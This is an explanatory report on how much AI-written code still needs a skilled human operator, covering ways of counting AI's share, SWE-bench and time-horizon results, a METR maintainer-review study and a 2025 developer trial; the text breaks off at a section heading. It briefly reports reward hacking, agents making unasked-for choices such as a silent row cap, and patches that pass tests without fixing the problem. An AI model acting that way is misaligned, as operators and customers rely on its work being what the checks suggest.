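# How much AI programming still needs a skilled human operator, and what counts as good enough code

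## What an operator does, and the ways to count AI's share of programming

Software development is the work of producing and maintaining computer programs, and it includes writing code, the instructions that a computer carries out. Since 2025 more and more code has come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase (all the files that make up a program), edit files, run commands and tests, and continue over many steps towards a stated goal. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. An agent's operator is the person who gives it a task, steers it and answers for the result. Steering means any human input after the first instruction that changes what the agent does, such as a correction, an interruption or an answer to its question.

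AI now writes most new code at several large firms. How much work that leaves for the operator, and how much skill the work takes, depends on what else must happen before anyone can use a program.

### One request, from idea to upkeep

Take a small online shop whose owner is thinking of letting customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet.

Someone first has to decide whether the shop should offer this. The customers who keep asking may be small businesses doing their tax returns, and a yearly statement by email would serve them better. Making that decision requires knowing the customers but doesn't require knowing how to program.

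The next step is specifying, which means turning the wish into definite requirements. Someone has to decide whether cancelled orders belong in the file, whether tax gets its own column, and whether three employees who share a company account may each download everything. Most of the answers come from bookkeeping, privacy law and the shop's own habits. A few depend on the existing software. For example, if the shop never stored the tax rate at the time of sale, the export cannot simply look it up. Teams usually write the answers into an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks.

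To write the code, a developer adds a button to the account page, a query that fetches the orders from the database, and a function that arranges them in rows. This requires knowing a programming language and this particular codebase, which is often harder to learn. The developer works on a branch, a separate version of the code, so the changes don't affect anyone else's work. They save progress in commits, which are groups of related edits that they can undo later.

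Testing partly involves imagining what could go wrong. For example, a product name containing a comma may spill into the next column, or a gift message that begins with an equals sign may turn into a formula when the customer opens the file. Developers write many such tests as code. A computer then runs automated checks on every proposed change, which include these tests, builds (which assemble the working program) and scans for known weaknesses.

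When the branch is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the main codebase. Before the change is added, someone other than the author, human or AI, examines it in a code review. Suppose the download link ends in the customer's number, and the code never checks that the number belongs to the logged-in account. Any customer could edit the link and receive a stranger's orders. Tests with a single customer would all pass, but a reviewer who can read code and has seen this kind of mistake before is likely to catch it.

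A maintainer, who has the authority to decide what enters the project, then merges the pull request (adds it to the main codebase) or rejects it. Maintainers sometimes reject working code because it duplicates an existing feature or because nobody will want to look after it in two years. To make that judgement, they need a view of where the project is going.

Upkeep begins once a release makes the new version available to users. The shop may start selling in a second currency, or a wholesale customer with 40,000 orders may press the export button at noon and slow the checkout for everybody. Whoever deals with this has to know how the live system behaves and understand the export code, possibly long after anyone last read it.

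### Three generations of tool

Autocomplete tools suggest the next lines while a developer types. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the first widely adopted one, GitHub Copilot, to June 2022. Autocomplete sped up writing code but did not change any other stage. From November 2022, developers could also use plain language to ask the chatbot ChatGPT for code, but they had to copy the answer into their own files.

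Agents appeared soon afterwards but did not work well at first. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), AutoGPT and similar programs of 2023 could write files and try again after a failure, but their models were too weak to sustain this. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, the best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Interactive agents, which work while the developer watches, became practical in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent explores the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work. The agent writes most of the code and does much of the testing. The developer approves the edits and remains responsible for merging them.

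Autonomous agents work unattended and hand back a finished change. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025, and Demirer and colleagues describe how it runs. A developer assigns it an issue. The agent starts up on a rented cloud computer, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts the result into a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification and can merge the work, send it back or drop it. For the shop's export, this generation of tools covers everything from the written issue to the pull request.

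*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) gives an idea of what is left for the operator to do. At Google, an agent worked alone for 11 hours to find and fix slow spots in a codebase with nearly 17,000 tests. Two of its optimizations shipped, and engineers rejected four others in review.

The generations describe ways of working more than products, since Claude Code and Codex can each run interactively or autonomously. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides the scale more finely, into six levels defined by what a human still has to approve. At the lowest level, a person approves every suggested line. Further up, the person approves each set of edits, then individual risky commands, then only the finished pull request or app. At the highest level, an agent starts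 maintenance work on its own, and people approve only exceptions and the policies that govern it. The paper also describes app builders that go beyond a pull request by creating a complete application and putting it online.

### Four quantities that go by the same name

A claim that AI does most of a firm's programming can be based on any of four quantities, which can differ widely. Suppose the shop's developer splits the export into five changes, gives each to an agent, and ends up with 400 new lines of code.

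| Quantity | Count for the export | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code lines written by AI | 380 of 400 lines | 95% |
| Share of changes made without steering | 2 of 5 changes | 40% |
| Share of working time saved | 6 of 20 hours | 30% |
| Share of planning decisions left to people | 10 of 12 decisions | 83% |

The 20 lines that the developer wrote by hand compare the customer's number with the logged-in account. Without them, the shop would leak its customers' orders, but they make up 5% of the code, and a line count treats them the same as 20 lines of button styling.

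Without AI, the job would have taken 20 hours: 4 for deciding and specifying, 10 for writing and testing, 3 for review and merging, and 3 for release and the first month of upkeep. With the agent, writing and testing take 2 hours, but review and merging take 5 because nobody at the shop knows the code yet, so the total is 14. Even if writing and testing took no human time, the job would still take 12 hours.

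Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Of the export's 12 planning decisions, the agent settled two without asking (the file format and a cap of 5,000 rows). The developer overlooked the cap, so the wholesale customer will receive an incomplete file. If the export also involved 40 execution decisions and the developer made 4 of them, people made 83% of the planning decisions but 27% of all decisions. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which decisions were counted. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

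A high share of unsteered changes can come from a capable agent or from an operator who never looks at the work and so never steers it. Time saved has to be estimated, because nobody directly observes how long the same job would have taken without AI.

Lines of code are the easiest to count, but the result still depends on how they are counted. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, could use Google's records, which log whether a person or an AI tool produced each byte as it enters a file. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged lines above 80%, while the company's leaders have said 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) reports a survey that asked engineers how much new code their organization had made "at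 least in part" with an AI tool. That wording would include a line that a person started typing and a tool completed.

### Whether a person is needed, and whether that person must program

A job may need a person at several points without needing a programmer at any of them. People often confuse the two needs.

The shop's owner could decide on the export, specify it, and check the downloaded file against the books without reading any code. Anthropic's session study describes a similar case, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the month-end close. Anthropic rates such a person an expert at the task. The leaking download link is harder to catch. The owner could find that fault too, by editing the link and seeing what comes back, but only after learning that links can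 fail this way. A person can know this about software without being able to write any. Jha and colleagues expect people with little programming knowledge to have difficulty spotting such weaknesses in the applications they create.

There is also more than one reason to keep a person involved. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 171 users of coding agents about who should do what. Of those who answered on each point, 86% said the human should have all or most of the final say on whether a change is ready to ship, and 66% said the agent should do all or most of the implementing and testing. The percentages are rough because the respondents came through the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn groups. They also reflect respondents' views about who ought to decide. Even if an agent could judge readiness perfectly well, the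 shop might still want a named person to answer to customers if the export leaks.

Some operators already skip checking the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the habit of accepting AI-written code with little or no inspection, describes how the developer Peter Steinberger ran about a hundred Codex agents at once on a single codebase without reading what they wrote. Software can therefore be produced without a human reading the code, though it may not be good enough.

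### Good enough for whom

The shop's owner will accept the export if the file opens and the totals match. The next developer has to be able to understand the code, which is why Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can build on it. Whoever pays for the computers also cares how much computing the code uses. Tran and colleagues link AI-generated C++ code in production at Google to a 5–8% rise in computing use. How much harm a fault could do matters as much as who judges the code. A misplaced column can be handled with an email apologizing for the mistake, while a leaked order history may bring in a regulator. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes more human oversight for tasks with greater regulatory impact.

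### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on how much of this work still needs a person, and each catches a different part of it.

- Tests of agents working alone score a result that no operator touched. They show what an agent can finish unaided once somebody else has chosen and specified the task.
- Controlled experiments assign developers, or their tasks, at random to work with or without AI. They are the best way to measure time saved, though the tools may have moved on by the time the results appear.
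- Session records show where operators steer and which decisions they make. They end when the session does: Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. Surveys add what operators believe about their own work, which can be mistaken.
- Public repositories, the openly visible homes of software projects, show who reviewed and merged a pull request. They usually leave out the conversation in which an operator steered the agent.
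- Company data can follow code all the way to a release, and so can show whether more code turns into more software. Developers choose for themselves when to take up a tool, so researchers need a fair comparison. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.
- Measurements of faults, security holes and upkeep show what got past the checks, as far as anyone has looked for it.
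- Case reports describe what one team managed with one setup, in more detail than any dataset. Many come from companies that sell the tools.

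## Tests of agents working alone, and what maintainers say of code that passes

Most figures on what agents can do without an operator come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In the example of the shop's export, a benchmark starts after the developer has written the issue and stops before a maintainer looks at the pull request.

### How an old bug becomes a test

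Suppose the shop's code is public, and last year a customer reported that a product called "Mug, blue" was split across two columns of the spreadsheet. A developer fixed the fault and added a test that exports a product with a comma in its name, and a maintainer merged both. A benchmark maker can turn this into a task. The agent gets the customer's report and the codebase as it stood just before the fix, but not the fix or the new test.

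Once the agent hands back its patch (a set of edits to the code), a computer runs two groups of tests on the result, and no person reads the code. The new test, which failed on the old code, now has to pass. Older tests, such as one that adds up the order totals, have to keep passing. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks from twelve popular Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025) examine its contents in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Three people independently checked every candidate task for a clear description, suitable tests and a possible solution, which removed more than two-thirds of the candidates. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The checkers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another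 52% within an hour. Only three would take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, since engineers working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needed between 8 and 84 minutes for four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes. Still, the human fixes for tasks in that under-15-minute group change five lines on average. Bug fixes make up 87% of the benchmark and new features 9%.

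The screening made the scoring fairer, but it also removed the vague requests that developers normally settle by asking somebody. Models have probably seen much of the remaining code and its fixes in training, because the projects are public, nearly half of the tasks come from a single one (the web framework Django), and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history when it runs the benchmark, so that an agent cannot look up the human fix. These precautions don't help if the model memorised the fix in training.

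A score also depends on the scaffold, the program that lets a model open and edit files and run commands. Brand and Denain note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

### Scores in late 2026

By June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had by then built a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It covers several programming languages and has 731 public tasks, plus a private set from commercial codebases. When the test came out in 2025, Scale AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score on the public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* listed 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, the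 average of five trials that Anthropic ran at the model's highest effort setting.

Scale also keeps leaderboards with a standard setup for running models. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, reported in September 2026 that Muse Spark 1.1 led both the public and commercial boards. Two newer benchmarks, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, use larger or harder tasks. People wrote DeepSWE's problems and tests from scratch instead of taking them from a project's history, and its solutions are about 5.5 times as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* calls the hardest part of the benchmark Diamond.

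| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public code | 93.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public code, Scale's board | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 | September 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial code, Scale's board | 51.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 | September 2026 |
| DeepSWE | 70% | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 |
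| FrontierCode Diamond | 13.4% | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 |

The gap between 93.0% and 61.5% on the same public tasks reflects different models as well as different scaffolds, because Anthropic's newest models had no entry on Scale's boards. Muse Spark's ten-point drop from public to commercial code is more informative because it compares the same model on both. Models are unlikely to have seen the commercial code in training, but that code may also be harder, so memorization of public code may not explain the whole drop.

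The June scores in the table predate several stronger models, but they show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58% on DeepSWE and 13.4% on FrontierCode Diamond in the same month, and Digital Applied lists it at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that were themselves wrong

OpenAI has given up on both of the standard benchmarks. It abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, in February 2026, according to CodingFleet. OpenAI had found flaws in the benchmark's design and signs of contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material during training. It told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but after checking that benchmark too, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

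The check began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task inside its codebase, running tests and reading nearby files, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks this way, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis, and counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The true share could be higher, since the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag did not get the deeper review.

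OpenAI sorts the faults into four main types, and the shop's comma bug can illustrate each of them.

- The tests are too strict. A hidden test calls a function named `quote_field`, which is what the original developer happened to name it, so a correct fix under any other name fails.
- The description leaves something out. The customer mentioned commas, but the hidden tests also require that semicolons work.
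- The tests cover too little. They export one product with one comma, so a patch that handles only the first comma passes.
- The description misleads. The customer suggested single quotation marks around the name, and the tests demand double ones.

Tests that cover too little raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them, so a score of 93.0% on SWE-Bench Pro is rather odd. A model with that score fails about 51 of the 731 tasks. By OpenAI's lower count, 200 tasks are broken, and only about 30 of those have tests that cover too little. Even if all the model's failures were among the other 170, it still passed some 120 tasks that OpenAI considers unfair to a correct solution. A strong model can sometimes guess an unstated detail from the conventions of the surrounding code, but it may also have seen the original fix. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and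 only the ability to guess would help with the shop's private code.

Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 5–10%, after inspecting 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve in mid-2025. They looked mainly for tasks that were unfairly hard. They also noted that a patch could pass the tests and still introduce a new bug, which would make the reported scores too high.

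### Measuring agents by the length of the task

A percentage on a benchmark has no meaning outside that benchmark. METR's time horizon is an attempt at a more general unit. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses an estimate. Each agent then attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for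 reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task was for.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve can take this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

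The number β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 has a 50% chance of success when *t* is two hours, because the exponent is then zero. Its chance is about 80% on a 30-minute task, which is two doublings shorter, and about 20% on an eight-hour task, which is two doublings longer. Its 80% horizon is therefore about half an hour, and this matters more than the 50% horizon to an operator who needs reliable results.

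The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. At a 50% success rate, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with some failures and be useless for many others.

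METR also warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a day of a colleague's work. Its human testers started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, but a developer who has spent years in a codebase can do the same job much faster. Every task also has clear success criteria that a computer can check.

Agents have improved very fast by these measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. In November METR published an updated assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports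 that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The year's result is therefore near the top of Cotra's range.

### Why the measurement is getting harder

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast improvement but warns that it is getting harder to measure. A shortage of long tasks is a large part of the difficulty. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that drove the calculation in the original set mostly took people eight hours or less. METR estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the agent fails. When an agent solves nearly every task, the curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond the data, and a few results either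 way can move that point by days. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The human times used for comparison are also less reliable for longer tasks. Paying several experts to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and Cotra notes that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's average leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so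 the estimated speed of improvement is more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a person needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is, on average, scarcely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption holds fairly well beyond half an hour, which is the range that matters for current agents.

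### The same kind of model on real work

Data from inside the AI companies gives much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on its researchers' use of agents. According to Udinmwen's report on them, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. This is close to the 50% success rate that defines METR's horizon, but for tasks of a few hours instead of a working week. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model while it trains, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

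In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such company data with what the benchmark trend would predict. He uses a general index of model ability to estimate that the best models on September 1, 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the difference arises because the estimate is for the best model anywhere, while the internal figures are for the models the two companies were using. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

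Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do one request in five, no agent could reach 80% at any task length, and the horizon would look tiny however good the agent was. Impossible tasks therefore make the 80% comparison harder on agents than one at 50%, but they don't explain why agents do so much better on monitoring than on inference code at the same company.

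METR's November update suggests that models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for code with tests, but much less well for choosing what to build, such as the shop owner's choice between an export button and a yearly statement by email.

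The Remote Labor Index uses a customer's standard instead of automated tests. It consists of real freelance projects in programming and other fields, including web apps, data analysis, architecture, graphic design, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same project and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In results from the Center for AI Safety, reprinted by Human Progress, the rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5.

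Fable 5 solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified. Much of the gap between 95% and 16.1% must come from drawing, sound and video, which language models have practised less, so the lower score is not a fair measure of AI-written code. But the projects also come as a client's brief with no tests, and an agent has to work out for itself when it has finished. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) applied a similar standard to tasks from Epoch AI's own work, again not only programming. None of the six models tested, which included the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

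### Four maintainers review code that passed

None of this isolates the effect of replacing tests with a human reviewer, because the tasks change too. In March 2026 METR published a study that kept the tasks the same. METR took patches that agents had already written for SWE-bench Verified and asked maintainers of the projects whether they would merge them.

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). Together their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests were failing good patches. Among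 the 27 issues those 31 covered, the maintainers found only one where a valid fix had failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. METR removed leftover debugging files so they would not count against the agents. It paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. For each pull request, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes, gave a main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

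The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, without being told which pull requests came from people and which from AI. All 47 had previously been merged, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%.

Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, and with their projects' earlier decisions, even about code that has been in use for years. METR therefore reports the models' results as a percentage of the human baseline of 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. Scores on the automated tests need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass.

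After the adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, which means about half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment the gap is about 35 points. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline of 68% comes from only 47 changes, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and the model in the example could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. Even at 62%, a considerable gap would remain.

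To check whether maintainers were rejecting nearly finished work over minor problems, METR lowered the standard and counted a patch as good if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models still scored only roughly half as high as they had on the tests.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers' mildest reason was code quality, meaning that a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. For the shop's comma bug, a patch might add forty lines that repeat what an existing function does. Patches that fixed the issue but broke something else were more serious. An agent might change the function that formats product names everywhere, so that the export works but every invoice now shows "Mug, blue" in quotation marks. The worst patches did not properly solve the issue. An agent that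 deletes commas from product names would pass a test that counts columns, but the customer would get a file with the wrong names.

The balance between these reasons shifted from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. With Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, although many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models. These differences matter a good deal to an operator, because someone who can't read code may miss poor style that the next person to work on the program will notice.

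METR also estimated that scores with maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on the tests, which would mean that the gap is widening. The evidence for this trend is thin. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if METR counts only the models that led when they were released. The trend is reversed in scikit-learn, although the gap itself appears in all three projects.

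### How far the result carries

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor who is told "please use the existing function" can revise the pull request and try again. An agent could do the same, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The single attempt makes the study useful for judging the need for operators, because it estimates how agents perform without human guidance. Feedback that improved the code would count as such guidance unless it came from another AI.

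The reviewing conditions were artificial and could have biased the results in either direction. Maintainers normally see the results of automated checks beside the code, but the old versions of the projects could no longer run them, so METR told the reviewers only that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents, because maintainers would often refuse a fix that came without one. A maintainer might have recognised an old human change despite the blinding, which would raise the human baseline and make the agents look worse than they were. With only four maintainers from three projects, one strict reviewer could also affect the results considerably.

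The tasks were also small, with human changes in the sample averaging about 17 lines. An earlier, smaller METR study in 2025 covered 18 much harder tasks, where human changes averaged over 500 lines. It tested one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code knowing that it came from an AI. METR reports that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on tests. The two studies differ too much to compare their numbers, but both found that AI code did worse under human review than on tests. METR adds that this gap makes it somewhat less surprising that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in its early 2025 trial.

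The newest model in the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and passed the tests on about two-thirds of the 95 issues. Claude Fable 5 has since passed the tests on 95% of the whole benchmark. If maintainers still rejected half of the patches that pass, they would merge a little under half of all its patches. If quality has kept improving as it did between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, they would merge far more. Higher scores do not guarantee more merged work, however, and a study of public repositories during the suspension of Claude Fable 5 found no link between the two.

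A score of 95% is therefore good evidence that an agent can, without help, take a small, clearly described problem in a well-tested codebase and write a change that runs and passes the tests. Maintainers would probably merge a smaller share of these changes at the first attempt, but we can't tell from the score how much smaller for the 2026 models. The shop's owner could hand over the comma bug with some confidence, but for the whole export, somebody would first have to decide what belongs in the file, and then think of testing the download link with a second customer.

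## Controlled experiments with developers

Experiments in which people do the work can give the shop's owner a better idea of how many hours an agent would save the developer, and whether a beginner with an agent could replace that developer. Benchmark scores can't show either. The experiments need to assign at random who works with AI and on which tasks.

### Why chance has to decide

Suppose a developer gives a spreadsheet export to an agent, repairs the checkout by hand, and finds that the export went twice as fast. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because the developer probably chose the export for looking like easy work for an agent. Comparing two developers has the same problem. The one who tries a new tool first may already be faster, or may have a project full of the routine code that AI writes well.

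A randomised controlled trial decides at random whether developers may use AI, so that developers eager to use it and tasks suited to it are about equally common in both groups. Randomising by task instead of by developer compares each developer's work with and without AI, which gives more precise results from a small group. But it only works with developers who are willing to do about half of their tasks without AI.

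### Slower with AI in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects they worked on in the study. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

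Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to work on, splitting anything longer than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the time they spent before the pull request and afterwards on changes that reviewers wanted, so handing in a hasty solution gained them little.

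The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval is 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that in the 19% estimate.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, they expected to take 76 minutes with AI, took 119, and believed afterwards that they had taken about 80. Outside experts were even further off: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks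 would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

The models in this trial are long out of date, but the gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own gains. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to be sceptical of figures that large.

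### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues also had the developers record their screens, and labelled their activity about every ten seconds. Removing faulty recordings left 84 hours of video covering 74 issues. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote instructions for the AI, waited for its output and checked it, and they were idle somewhat more often.

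The developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, so even instant answers would have saved only about 5 of the 119 minutes in the example above. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

The researchers looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. The slowdown was greater on issues a developer already knew well. Similarly, a developer who has maintained the shop's order database for years might write the export query faster than they could explain to an agent which of three date columns to trust.

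Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the result. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. AI-assisted work contained 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so the developers may have done more than the issue required. But those who said they had done so slowed down less. Reviewers did not send back noticeably more work either. But such comparisons divide 16 people into very small groups, and the researchers call them speculative.

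It's also unclear how well the average would apply to other developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* models repeats of the trial elsewhere, assuming that results vary as much as they do between medical and economic trials. The expected range for a repeat is from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66–79% probability that the average effect is a slowdown. On that reading, the trial disproves the belief that AI always speeds up expert work, but predicts very little about how AI would affect another team.

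### The repeat, and a confusing minus sign

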